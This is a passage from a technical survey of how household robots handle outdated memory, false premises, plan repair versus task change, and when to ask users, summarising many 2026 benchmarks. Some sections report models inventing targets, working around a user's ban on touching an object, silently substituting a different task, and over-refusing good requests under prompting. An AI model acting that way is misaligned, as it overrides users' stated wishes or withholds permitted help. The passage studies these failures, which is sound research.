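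A larger test used simulated scenes and covered only planning. The researchers moved 88 objects but left their old places in memory. They counted a correction only if the planner both added the new place and removed the old one. It did both for 76 objects when the user named the object and for 77 when the user showed a photograph. On the next request, the planner chose the right place 83 and 85 times, respectively. At least seven follow-up requests in each group therefore succeeded despite an incomplete correction, perhaps because the new place was in memory alongside the old one.

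The remaining failures point to a limit of the validator, which checks that a plan contains an update but not that the update is true or complete. A planner that misidentifies the ham can therefore pass the check with a false entry. Wang and colleagues didn't run the system without the validator, so we don't know how many corrections the planner would have made unprompted.

CarryOn's memory distinguishes places the robot found empty, which have an entry, from places it has never seen, which have none. It treats every entry as not yet checked, which is cautious but wasteful. Each entry records objects and a description but not the time, so a carrot seen a minute ago looks the same as one seen last week. Each update also overwrites the old entry, erasing history that can help when an old routine returns.

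### How many contradictions to wait for

CarryOn corrects an entry after one look. If the detector misses one mug in ten, this will sometimes replace a true record with a false one. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) describes a module that can wait for repeated contradictions. It stores each experience as (s, a, s′), where the agent took action a in situation s and the result was s′. When the agent repeats an action in the same situation, the module checks how often the new result occurred before. A result counts as surprising if its past frequency is below a threshold ε, and the module starts to verify the record after a set number of surprises in a row.

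Suppose ε is 0.05 and the robot has looked at the counter ten times in the morning. If it saw the mug every time, an empty counter has a past frequency of 0, which is below ε, so it counts as a surprise. If it saw the mug nine times, an empty counter has a frequency of 0.1 and isn't a surprise. The module is therefore suited to detecting changes in a pattern, such as the household now keeping its mugs in a cupboard. To do the errand, the robot still has to detect that the counter is empty now, whether or not that is unusual.

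To verify a record, the module repeats the action several times, deletes the old results and stores the new ones. Yin and Du calculate how many repetitions are enough. If an action has K possible results, then

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

repetitions give an estimate whose total error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ. (This ε is the permitted error, not the surprise threshold.) If the action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. But to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no result to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the formula asks for 220 repetitions (K = 2, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05). They also have to be independent, which 220 looks from one spot in a kitchen are not. So the guarantee is of practical use to a robot mainly where results hardly vary.

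When an action is unsafe or impossible to repeat, the module stops the agent from using the doubtful record, queues the question, and waits until the agent comes across the situation again. This is a useful addition to the three states, because the robot neither trusts the record nor declares it false. However, waiting slows recovery. In one test with two changes, the agent recovered by episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions at once.

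An agent that always relies on its newest record can keep avoiding a move that has become safe. Yin and Du tested this seemingly simpler rule in FrozenLake, a standard test game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. After the first change to the grid, the agent learned that moving down led into a hole. The second change made the move safe again, but the agent never chose it in 381 actions, so it never found out, and it failed all 20 attempts. With the verification module, it succeeded in 15 of 20. When every method had the same budget of 310 interactions after the changes, the agent with the module succeeded 31 times, while the best alternative, which erased its records at intervals, succeeded 18 times.

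A household robot can get stuck in the same way. If it finds the dishwasher locked during a wash and stores "locked" without a time, it will keep avoiding the dishwasher and never see that it has been unlocked. A fact the robot has checked and found false needs a time to be checked again, just as a sighting does.

Yin and Du also tested the module on a small wheeled robot in a maze of cardboard boxes that held a red, a green and a blue block. The robot had to find the blue one. After it had stored the blue block's location, Yin and Du swapped the blue and green blocks. A robot with a fixed memory kept driving to the old location, where the green block now stood, and a robot without a memory didn't find the blue block reliably. The robot with the module detected the wrong block, corrected its record and found the blue one again. Shifting the block by a few centimetres or adding an obstacle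 to the path did not mislead it. But the maze was small and the robot had a ready-made navigation map, so the experiment is more a demonstration of the idea than a test of how useful it would be in a home.

The module tolerated the small shifts because it compared objects by remembered place, not exact position. Choosing how much detail to compare is a problem in other tasks too. On a simulated shopping website, the module used almost 39 verification steps per episode when it ignored product details such as colour, because it kept comparing different situations as if they were the same. When it included some of these details, it used about 1.5 steps. A robot that records every mug only as "mug" would create the same kind of conflict whenever it saw the red mug.

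### When a model trusts the record over the view

These methods assume that the robot's model will detect a contradiction if it is given the old record and the new observation together. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption on an 8-by-8 FrozenLake grid. The agent's memory held 64 claims, one for each cell, for example that the ice at (2,5) is safe to walk on. The researchers then turned some safe cells into holes and some holes into safe cells, always leaving a route to the goal. At every step the agent received the whole current grid, either as text or as an image.

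Six models judged which claims were stale, and four of them also had to cross a text version of the grid. The agents attempted this with no memory, with all 64 claims unchecked, or with a filtered memory. To filter the memory, the model first checked the claims in batches of ten and removed those it judged stale. The table shows how often the agent died when the changes came in clusters and about 14% of the claims were stale. Each figure is based on 250 runs.

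| Model | No memory | Unchecked memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

In one run, GPT-4o had a stored claim that cell (5,4) was safe, but the current grid showed a hole there. The agent walked into the hole on its ninth step. With that claim removed, it went around the hole and reached the goal. The effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, lost the most by relying on its memory, and Qwen3.6-Plus lost little. When cells changed during the run instead, GLM-5.1 died slightly less often with unchecked memory (3.2%) than without any memory (4.8%).

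GPT-4o still died in 66.0% of runs when it had to check all 64 claims at once. In a separate test of detection alone, it was most accurate when checking one claim at a time and got worse as the batches grew. A robot that first selects the records its plan depends on would have fewer to check at once.

To filter well, a model must read the scene correctly, and the models differed most in this skill. Sun and Zhang scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are stale with the share of stale claims that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. From text, the four models in the table averaged more than 0.88. From images of the same grids, scores ranged from 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus to 0.067 for GLM-5.1. Qwen3.6-Plus did about as well with images as with text, so the images were legible.

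GLM-5.1 seems to have described its memory instead of the image. It flagged 4.5% of the false claims that a hole was safe and 5.0% of the true claims that ice was safe, so its answers hardly depended on what the image showed. In one case it described a dark hole as light blue ice. It also gave every judgement the maximum confidence, so discarding low-confidence answers would have caught none of these errors. A robot using such a model could confirm that the mug is on the counter even when its camera shows the counter is empty.

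The experiment shows that some models follow a stored claim against plain evidence, but its death rates don't show that a robot is safer without a memory. Sun and Zhang sometimes write of "unobserved" holes, but their agents saw every cell at every step, so memory could only distract them. An ordinary path-finding program with the same grid would never have walked into a hole. A robot at a desk in the study, however, can't see the kitchen, so it needs its memory to know to drive to the counter and not to the bathroom.

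Sun and Zhang's own image runs support the same conclusion. GPT-4o and GLM-5.1 read the images poorly, and both reached the goal more often with unchecked memory than with none. With scattered changes, for example, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 23% of runs with the stale memory and in none without it. Most of the memory's claims were still true, and they made up for what the models failed to see. Each condition had only 30 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. CarryOn's simulated scenes give firmer evidence of how much a correct memory helps. With no initial view of any scene, the planner chose the right place for all 88 named objects when it had a memory and for 77 when it didn't, and memory cut the typical time to decide from 28.6 to 7.0 seconds. For a robot with a partial view, the better policy is to use memory to choose where to look and then check what is there with the camera.

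### Keeping the latest state in use

A model can also return to an old state after receiving the new one. The dynamic-tracking part of *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, which includes the book that moves from bed to box to desk, tests for this in 1,052 episodes. The agent receives a history in which an object's place or condition changes amid unrelated activity, and must then act on the latest state. The history already includes the change, so these episodes test whether a model uses the newest information, not whether it would notice a change by itself.

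Without an added memory system, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, succeeded in 53.9% of these episodes. GPT-5.4 reached 46.7% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 25.8%. Newer models may do better, but a longer record alone probably won't solve the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini as many past images as would fit in its input, its average success across all parts of the benchmark fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and each step took over nine times as long. In 61.3% of the 400 failures they examined, the error began when the model acted on something its own history contradicted.

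Explicitly updating stored facts helped much more. The paper's memory system keeps a graph of objects and replaces an old relation when a new observation contradicts it. This system raised GPT-5.4-mini's success in dynamic tracking from 25.8% to 58.1%, and a different system, TeleMem, raised it to 72.0%.

TeleMem did very badly, however, on the part of the benchmark that tests whether an agent remembers what it learned from a failed action, such as that a drawer is locked. With TeleMem, the model succeeded in 4.2% of episodes, compared with 19.0% without any added memory and 44.1% with the researchers' own system, which stores actions and their outcomes separately from object locations. A robot that performed like TeleMem would often go straight to the mug's latest location and then try to open a drawer it had found locked an hour earlier.

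## Telling a new plan from a new task

Once the robot has recorded that the counter is empty, it has to work out whether it can still do the errand as the user asked. It can run its planner on the corrected environment model and check whether any plan still reaches the user's stated result under the user's stated conditions. If one does, the robot only needs plan repair. Otherwise, any way forward is a task change.

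### What the planner needs for the test

The planner can run this test only if the task is in a form it can check. In *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026) score success with a formula that has two parts suited to this test. The first lists where each object must end up, and the second lists procedures the robot must have followed, checked against the record of completed actions. In their cooking tasks, meat on the serving plate counts only if the robot cooked it first. For a user who wants the blue mug while a baby sleeps in the bedroom, the first part is "the blue mug is on the desk" and the second is "the robot never entered the bedroom".

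Some planners check only the final state, so they can't handle a condition that applies to the whole run. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a task with such a condition, in which a user asks the robot to open every closed door except the one to the home office. To handle it, the paper adds a flag that switches on when an action breaks the condition, and the planner accepts only plans that leave the flag off. If entering the bedroom switches the flag on, the planner has to find another way to the mug or report that there isn't one.

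A language model translates the user's words into these results and conditions, and the test can't detect a mistake in the translation. In 150 tasks on symbolic models of five buildings, OntoPlan returned 149 plans, all executable, but completed only 89% of the tasks. Most failures came from matching a phrase to the wrong object or place before planning began.

A positive result is also more trustworthy than a negative one because it comes with a plan that the robot can check step by step. A negative result means only that the planner found no plan using the objects and places it knows about. Until the robot has opened the dishwasher, it should therefore treat the task as possible and the search as plan repair.

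When a task rests on a false premise, whether a new plan changes the task depends on what the user meant. For example, a user might ask for "the blue mug from the kitchen counter" when no mug is there. If the user mentioned the counter only to help the robot find the mug, taking it from the dishwasher is still the same task. But if the household owns two blue mugs and the user meant the one on the counter, the location was part of the description, so bringing the other mug would change the task.

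### The same kitchen, different words

The result of the test depends on what the user said as much as on what the robot finds.

| What the robot finds | What the user said | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| the blue mug is broken and a red one is on the shelf | "bring me a mug" | plan repair: bring the red mug |
| the same | "bring me the blue mug" | task change |
| the blue mug is in a dishwasher with 90 minutes to run | nothing about time | plan repair: wait |
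| the same | "I need it in ten minutes" | task change |
| the blue mug is on the bedside table | nothing about the bedroom | plan repair: fetch it from there |
| the same | "stay out of the bedroom" | task change |

The test relies on the user's words, so it can be too strict or too loose about what the user wants. Someone may say "the blue mug" only because they pictured that one. The robot then treats using a red mug as a task change, even if the red mug would do, and at worst asks a needless question. Someone who says "a mug" may get the one holding the paintbrushes, because nothing in the request rules it out.

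The test also misses conditions that the user left unstated. Waiting 90 minutes for the dishwasher passes if the user mentioned no time, and so does stopping the machine and delivering a dirty mug. A designer could add default conditions that apply unless the user lifts them, for example that drinks and crockery arrive clean and within fifteen minutes. The robot would then class both options as task changes. But each default condition makes more tasks impossible as stated, so the robot would have to ask the user more often.

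The bedroom condition can still be in force after the reason for it is gone. If the baby wakes and a parent carries it to the living room, the user would probably let the robot into the bedroom, but hasn't said so. A robot that enters anyway has changed the task based on its own guess about why the user set the condition.

### Finding what stands in the way

If the test fails and the robot doesn't know the reason, it can only report that it has no plan. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) calls such a reason an excuse and formally defines it as a smallest change to the facts that would make the task solvable. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds excuses in reasonable time in practical settings.

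Suppose the blue mug is in a locked cabinet and the robot has no key. If the planner changes the fact "the cabinet is locked" to "the cabinet is unlocked", it finds a plan, so the lock is an excuse that the robot can usefully report to the user. But the planner would also find a plan if the mug were on the counter, which also changes only one fact. The robot therefore can't choose between the two by counting changes alone. It should prefer a change that somebody can make.

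In *Plan Failure Analysis*, Baral, Son and colleagues (2016) build this preference into their definition. In their example, a person asks a robot to build a second stack of blue blocks, but the robot is one blue block short. The planner could solve the problem by adding the assumption that one of the robot's other blocks is blue, which they call a wishful analysis. They exclude this by letting the planner add new facts and actions only if each new fact changes its value during the plan. The robot could therefore buy paint and paint a block blue, but the planner could not add the fact that the block was blue from the start.

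A planning problem is ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of actions, and I and G are as before. An analysis adds facts Af and actions Ac so that the enlarged problem has a solution. One analysis is better than another if its added actions are a proper subset of the other's, so asking for one of the person's blocks is better than asking for two.

G stays the same throughout, so this method looks for help with the original task and never proposes a red mug. It can add an action that asks for permission. For the mug on the bedside table, this is the step "ask to enter the bedroom", after which the rest of the plan works. If the user agrees, the user has lifted the condition, and the robot hasn't changed the task on its own. Baral and colleagues assume that the person is cooperative and will say yes. A household robot can't assume that, so it has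 to wait for an answer at this step.

### Explaining a failure and checking the explanation

An excuse starts from facts that the robot believes. If the blue mug isn't in any of the places on the robot's list, the obstacle may be something it doesn't know about. Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues built a robot called Dora that can reason about such cases, which they describe in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*. Dora's knowledge has three layers:

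- Instance knowledge describes this building, such as which rooms Dora has found and what is in them.
- Default knowledge describes buildings in general. It includes, for instance, a probability of 0.8 that a meeting room contains a magazine.
- Diagnostic knowledge describes how actions can fail and which defaults might be missing. Dora uses it only after a failure, because it makes planning slower.

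In the researchers' main example, someone switches Dora on in an unfamiliar office and asks it to find a magazine. It has neither a magazine nor a meeting room on record. The planner therefore begins with assumptions: that an unexplored opening leads to a meeting room (probability 0.30), and that the room contains a magazine (0.8). The whole plan has a 0.24 chance of working. The planner looks for the plan π with the lowest value of

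c(π) = Σ c(aᵢ) + (1 − Π ρ(aᵢ)) R

where c(aᵢ) is the cost of step i, ρ(aᵢ) its probability of success, and R the reward for reaching the goal. The steps of this plan cost 207. If R were 1,000, the total would be 207 + 0.76 × 1,000 = 967. As Dora searches rooms and finds nothing, the probabilities fall and the totals rise. When no plan has an acceptable total, Dora declares failure. In an uncertain world, then, a negative result of the plan-or-task test rests on a threshold that a designer chose.

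Dora searched the meeting room and then the office without seeing a magazine. It then looked for an explanation, a set of extra assumptions under which its past actions would have led to what it saw. The planner adds different assumptions before the first action and replays the actions until the results match. It could easily get a match by dropping the assumption that the magazine was in the meeting room, because Dora would then have had no reason to expect to find it there. Hanheide and colleagues prevent this by requiring the explanation to include a specific location for the magazine.

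Dora's explanation was that the meeting room had a container with the magazine inside, which relied on two new defaults: that meeting rooms have containers and that containers hold magazines. Dora then planned to find a person and ask four questions: whether there was a container in the room, whether a magazine was in it, and whether each of the two defaults was usually true. A yes to the first two questions corrects the map of this building, while a yes to the other two changes the defaults, so Dora would consider containers in its next search.

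A robot with these abilities could recover when the dishwasher isn't on its list. After searching every surface in the kitchen without finding the mug, it could guess that the room has a closed container it doesn't know about, and ask if that's right. It needs to ask because several explanations usually fit. The mug could just as well be in the user's car or in another person's hand.

### Changing the plan without starting again

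Often the test succeeds, and the robot has to fit a few new steps into a plan it has already begun. Vijayakumar and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot arm that discovers hidden objects as it works. The arm puts groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a lidded box in the kitchen tasks, and cooks and serves meat in the grill tasks. The goal never changes during a task, so every correction is plan repair.

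Their system makes three decisions when a new object appears:

1. It decides whether the plan needs a correction. This is the case if the object belongs to the task and the remaining steps don't deal with it, or if it is irrelevant but blocks a place the robot needs. A phone lying where a mug has to go must move, while a phone elsewhere can stay.
2. It decides which steps can continue while a vision-language model works out the correction. If the phone blocks the box for the mugs, the arm can carry on with the groceries.
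3. It decides where the new steps go. Urgent ones go first, and the others go after a later step or at the end.

Over 14 versions of the tasks, with 10 trials each, the system succeeded in 92.1% of trials, and the best of four other planners succeeded in 45.0%. Part of this lead depends on worked examples in the prompt for the grill tasks, which raised the system's success on those tasks from 22% to 88% but helped the other planners little. Without examples, the system succeeded in 68.6% of all trials and the best other planner in 43.6%. The simulator gave every planner an exact list of the visible objects and their locations.

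The researchers then varied what the system did with new steps, in the seven main versions that contain hidden objects:

| Treatment of the new steps | Success in the kitchen | Success at the grill |
|---|---|---|
| insert them according to urgency | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| always put them first | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| always put them last | 52.5% | 30.0% |
| rewrite the whole remaining plan | 75.0% | 56.7% |

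Rewriting the whole plan did worse than adding to it, which suggests that a robot should keep the parts of a plan that still work. The vision-language model was not good at judging urgency, and its first proposal was right for only 58.8% of the objects. Much of the success came from checks and second attempts. Only 44 of the 140 trials ran without a recorded failure, another 85 recovered from failures, and 11 failed. The program that checks plans caught 179 of the 257 failures before the arm moved.

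The phone also shows a limit of the plan-or-task test. The goal lists where mugs and groceries belong but doesn't mention phones, so moving the phone counts as plan repair wherever the robot puts it, though its owner might disagree. As with the late mug, the robot would treat the move as a task change only if there were a default condition, such as leaving personal belongings where they are.

Robots that a learned model controls directly have no written plan to insert steps into. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested how ten such models cope with a change in the middle of a task. In the simulator, an arm carries out five instructions in a row, and one change, such as a moved block or a shifted camera, affects one of them. Each case has three runs with the same history. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the change is already there when the affected instruction begins, and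 in the third, it happens while the arm is moving.

Across 1,377 cases per model, average success on the affected instruction was 69.9% in the first run, 60.5% in the second and 63.0% in the third. Each model's success rate fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points when the change arrived mid-motion. These figures understate the drop, because the change took effect in only 45 to 81% of a model's cases and the rest kept their original outcome.

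Changes to what the robot sees, such as camera noise, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start, apparently because the arm had already covered part of the way. For changes to the scene or the robot itself, the timing made no detectable difference. When a block had moved, the arm passed through the block's old position in only 27 of 150 failed runs, so most failures did not come from reaching for the block there.

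Even when a model completed the affected instruction, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one than in the unchanged run. This is another reason to check every change against all the remaining steps.

In a smaller set of 230 cases, the user changed the task by giving a new instruction. The models did 9.4 points worse when the instruction arrived in mid-motion than when they had it from the start. This was the only kind of change that clearly hurt performance by arriving late, although the sample was too small to show the effect for any single model. A robot that has to ask whether the red mug will do should therefore ask before it starts to carry the mug away.

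### Acting on a premise that is false

The user's picture of the home also goes out of date. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people misremembered where an object was in about one of every seven attempts. So a robot will regularly receive instructions about objects that are somewhere else or don't exist. It has to notice this before it can run the plan-or-task test.

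Vision-language-action models often repeat a learned movement even when the scene or the instruction has changed. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks on which these models succeed over 90% of the time. They told a model to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, but removed the bottle. The arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When the instruction was a string of random letters, it made nearly the same movement as before.

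These are observations of single cases, without rates, but the researchers also measured how the models performed when the object was only moved. When it was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. The third, π0.5, sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

In these cases the stale fact is in the trained model itself, so a belief update can't change it. That probably explains the difference from CALVIN-MAX, where the arm seldom passed through a block's old position. LIBERO tests models on almost the same layouts they trained on, so they can succeed by repeating a movement, while the models in CALVIN-MAX were tested in a scene they hadn't trained in.

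Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, measured the problem on a large scale. They kept LIBERO's scenes but rewrote the instructions so that nobody could carry them out. Some instructions contradict themselves, some name an object that isn't there, some describe the layout wrongly ("the bowl next to the plate" when the bowl is elsewhere), and some require something physically impossible. Eight models attempted each of the 1,413 instructions from five starting positions, with and without a prompt to check the premises first.

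Without the prompt, the models still completed the original LIBERO task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of runs. When the instruction named a missing object, they completed the original task in 64.3% of runs, averaged across models. Similarly, a home robot told to "bring the green mug" when there isn't one would bring the blue mug because it usually carries that one, changing the task without anyone having decided to.

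A failed run doesn't mean the model noticed the problem. Hou and colleagues looked at tasks that a model completed when given a valid instruction but failed when given an impossible one. On average, the arm still made 59 to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, depending on the model. They call this "Failed Persistence", and anyone who counted only completed tasks would mistake it for caution.

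The prompt to check premises did not reliably help. No model improved on all four measures of how it moved. Completion of the original task under impossible instructions fell by 20.8 points for π0-FAST and by 5.4 for OpenVLA, but their success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models in general. A model of this kind produces only movements, so it can't report that the green mug doesn't exist and can at best keep still. The check belongs in the planner that decides what instruction to pass on.

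### Planners that find a way when there isn't one

A vision-language model used as a planner can at least answer in words. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models hold back when given instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. It paired 1,250 images from robot datasets with 6,069 of these instructions. Some name missing objects, some are ambiguous ("move the wooden block" with several in view), some depend on the user's taste, and some are impossible.

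The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back from acting on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which is made for planning robot actions, did so on 16.5%. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 41.3% for missing objects but 2.6% for ambiguous ones. A robot with such a planner might report that it sees no blue mug, but if it saw two, it would almost always just take one.

The researchers sorted the cases in which GPT-5.4 went ahead. In the largest group, 964 cases, it picked one of several possible targets. In 430 cases it invented a target that wasn't in the image. It also invented workarounds. In 188 cases it planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something the robot had no sensor for, and in 180 it turned contradictory demands into an ordinary plan. More reasoning effort made it hold back less often, perhaps because the model had more opportunity to construct such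 plans.

Not all of these cases are clear mistakes under the plan-or-task test. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed to search for an object that wasn't in view. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it uses only a still image, but in a real kitchen searching would often be the right repair. In another 137, the model tried to get round a ban on touching something by using another object or an indirect method. If the user said "give me the red block without touching it", pushing it across with a ruler arguably meets the stated condition. Under the benchmark, a robot should also hold back when someone asks it to turn off a monitor that is already off. The plan-or-task test leads to the same outcome for a different reason, which is that the result already holds and so the plan has no steps.

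Instructions in the prompt made a large difference. On 1,000 of the tasks, adding an explicit policy of holding back when appropriate raised Gemini Robotics ER's score from 18.2% to 90.8%, and adding examples raised it to 93.6%. With both the policy and examples, GPT-5.4 Mini went from 15.4% to 88.6%. However, the benchmark contains no ordinary instructions that a robot should follow, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Given what a similar prompt did to π0-FAST and OpenVLA, the prompted models might also refuse many good requests.

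### Giving up too soon

Su and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake. They paired each instruction sending a robot to an object in a particular room with a false version, in which a language model had replaced the object with a plausible one that wasn't there. A detector searched every view of the room to confirm that the replacement was absent. A robot has to reach the room, look around, and report either "found" or "not found". The main test has 718 pairs in ten buildings that the robots hadn't seen in training.

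One simple solution is to add "not found" to a navigation model's possible answers, but the model then tends to give that answer too early. It learns by imitating example searches. There are many sensible ways to search a room, and the examples don't clearly show when a search is complete. The researchers' own system, ROAM, uses a trained model to find the room and then a language model to direct the search, with an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction.

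| System | Share of the room's objects seen | Reached the right room | Reached it and answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| navigation model with "not found" added | 69.5% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 82.8% | 62.6% | 41.4% |

Among robots that reached the room, about 63%, 64% and 66% answered correctly (the last column divided by the one before it). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, since half of the instructions are true. So most of ROAM's advantage came from getting to the right room, and even after a longer search its answer was wrong about a third of the time. The language models in this test are old, and newer ones may judge the evidence better.

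Su and colleagues also designed a score that penalizes overly short or long searches. If the robot reaches the room and answers correctly, its score is the share of the room's objects it saw, multiplied by a factor for the length of the search. The factor is 1 if the search is as long as a reference search, and it falls to 0.5 if the search is half or twice that length. ROAM scored lower with GPT-4o (5.6%) than with GPT-3.5 (6.1%) because its searches with GPT-4o were more than twice as long. The navigation model scored 4.2%. A longer search may well be worthwhile for a user waiting for a mug if it makes "not found" more reliable, so a designer could penalize long searches less.

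In 55.7% of the cases where ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly reported that an existing object was missing, it had never reached the room. Another 31.0% of these errors came from trouble recognising the object, and 13.3% from a poor search. A robot could avoid many errors of the first kind if it reported "not found" only when its records show that it has been in the room and had a clear view of the likely places.

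Even a justified "not found" covers only the room named in the instruction. The benchmark ends there, but the plate that the user remembers in the kitchen may be in the lounge. Searching the lounge is still plan repair if any plate will satisfy the request, or if the user wants that particular plate, wherever it is.

OntoPlan can also go back to the user. Nam and colleagues gave it 10 infeasible requests, such as fetching a skateboard in a building that has none. It asked for clarification or an alternative in 9 cases and planned for the wrong object or goal in 1. The two systems they compared it with couldn't ask. One planned for the wrong object or goal 3 times. The other did so once and made 1 plan that couldn't run. Both returned no plan for the remaining requests. With only 10 requests, OntoPlan's true rate of asking could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

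On 10 ambiguous requests, such as "bring the book I was reading yesterday", OntoPlan reached the goal in 8 when a person answered its questions, but in only 1 when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions. In both sets of requests, OntoPlan could treat its records of the building as complete, so it could rule out the skateboard without searching. A robot in a home can't rule out objects this way.

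## Choosing between acting, looking again and asking

When the user has asked for the blue mug and the counter is empty, bringing the red mug counts as a task change under the plan-or-task test, and searching for the blue one counts as plan repair. The test doesn't determine which the robot should try. The robot can bring the red mug, look further or ask, and each option has a drawback.

### Doubts about the world and doubts about the user

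The robot can look in the dishwasher to find out whether the blue mug is there, but it can't learn from any sensor whether the user would accept the red one. Quartey notes that a single confidence score can hide this difference. The robot should instead record which statement each doubt concerns, so that it can work out what evidence would resolve that doubt.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, turn this into a calculation for software agents that serve shop and airline customers. The agent writes down several readings of the customer's request and estimates, for each reading k, a probability distribution p_k over its next action. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is 0 when one action is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. If p̄ is the average of the distributions, its entropy splits into two parts:

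H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − mean of H(p_k)] + mean of H(p_k)

The part in brackets measures how far the readings disagree about what to do. If it exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the customer. The last term measures the doubt that remains within each reading. If only the last term is high, the agent checks its records.

Suppose the robot considers two readings of the request for a mug, "any mug" and "only the blue one". The first leads it to bring the red mug and the second to open the dishwasher. Its total uncertainty is 0.69, all of which comes from disagreement between the readings, so it should ask. Now suppose the user has already ruled out the red mug, and the robot can't decide between the dishwasher and a cupboard. The total is again 0.69, but the robot has the same doubt under both readings, so it should look.

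In the customer-service tasks, 89.1% of the missing information was in records and company rules. The share may be quite different in a kitchen. With a small language model as the agent, the full method completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for an agent that could only ask, 22.9% for one that could only check, and 17.4% for one that could do neither. The agent that could only check did slightly better than the full method on airline tasks, but worse than the agent that could do neither on shop tasks.

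Li and colleagues settle the customer's wishes first, because those wishes can affect which record to check. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) usually have their robot look first, because what it sees can improve the question. Their robot arm had a camera on its hand and had to pick out one object on a table. When a user wanted one of several medicines, the arm first moved its camera to read the packages, and could then ask about the medicines by name instead of by colour or position.

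One study compared four methods in nine scenes, running each method once per scene. The method that let the robot arm both move its camera and ask the user found the right object in all nine. Two methods that could ask but not move the camera each succeeded in seven scenes and failed in the two where the object was out of view. In three of their successes, the user had to supply a detail that the camera could have read from another angle.

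A user can sometimes settle a doubt about the world too. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to collect all the mugs in a room. It can walk round a vase that blocks its view, open the closet, or ask whether there are any more mugs. Their design, which they haven't yet built, weighs how much doubt each action would remove against the effort and risk involved. So the kind of doubt narrows the choice, but the robot still needs a way to compare the effort and risk of the remaining options.

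### What a question is worth

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a measure for this called the value of information, which is how much learning something before deciding is expected to improve the result. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to agents that must either clarify a request or commit to an action. For each question, the agent averages the expected result of acting after the answer over the possible answers, then subtracts the expected result of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

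Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work this out for a robot arm that has just failed at a task. The robot has a prepared repair for each possible cause. If the object slipped because the grip was weak, it squeezes harder, and if the object is heavy, it lifts differently. They measure costs in retries:

- The right repair costs 1.
- A wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to undo it and start over, so the total is 11.
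- A question costs 3.
- The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. If it acts at once, its expected cost is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

If it asks, it pays 3 for the question. It then follows the answer, or falls back on its own diagnosis if the answer was no use:

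3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when 11 − 10p = 6 − 1.5p, which gives p = 5/8.5, or about 0.59. Below that, the robot should ask. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80%, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

With a question cost of c instead of 3, the threshold becomes (8 − c)/8.5:

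| Cost of a question | Ask if the robot's diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 8 or more | never ask |

Asking isn't always worthwhile, even when it carries no penalty. The person is sometimes wrong, so a robot that is right more than 94% of the time on its own would do slightly worse by following the person's answers.

Let r be the probability that the robot chooses correctly after hearing the answer. Asking then costs 3 + 11 − 10r, which is less than 11 − 10p only if r − p is greater than 0.3. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the robot's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. This threshold is the cost of the question divided by the extra cost of a mistake, so it falls to 10 points if mistakes cost 30 extra instead of 10.

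### The same costs in the kitchen

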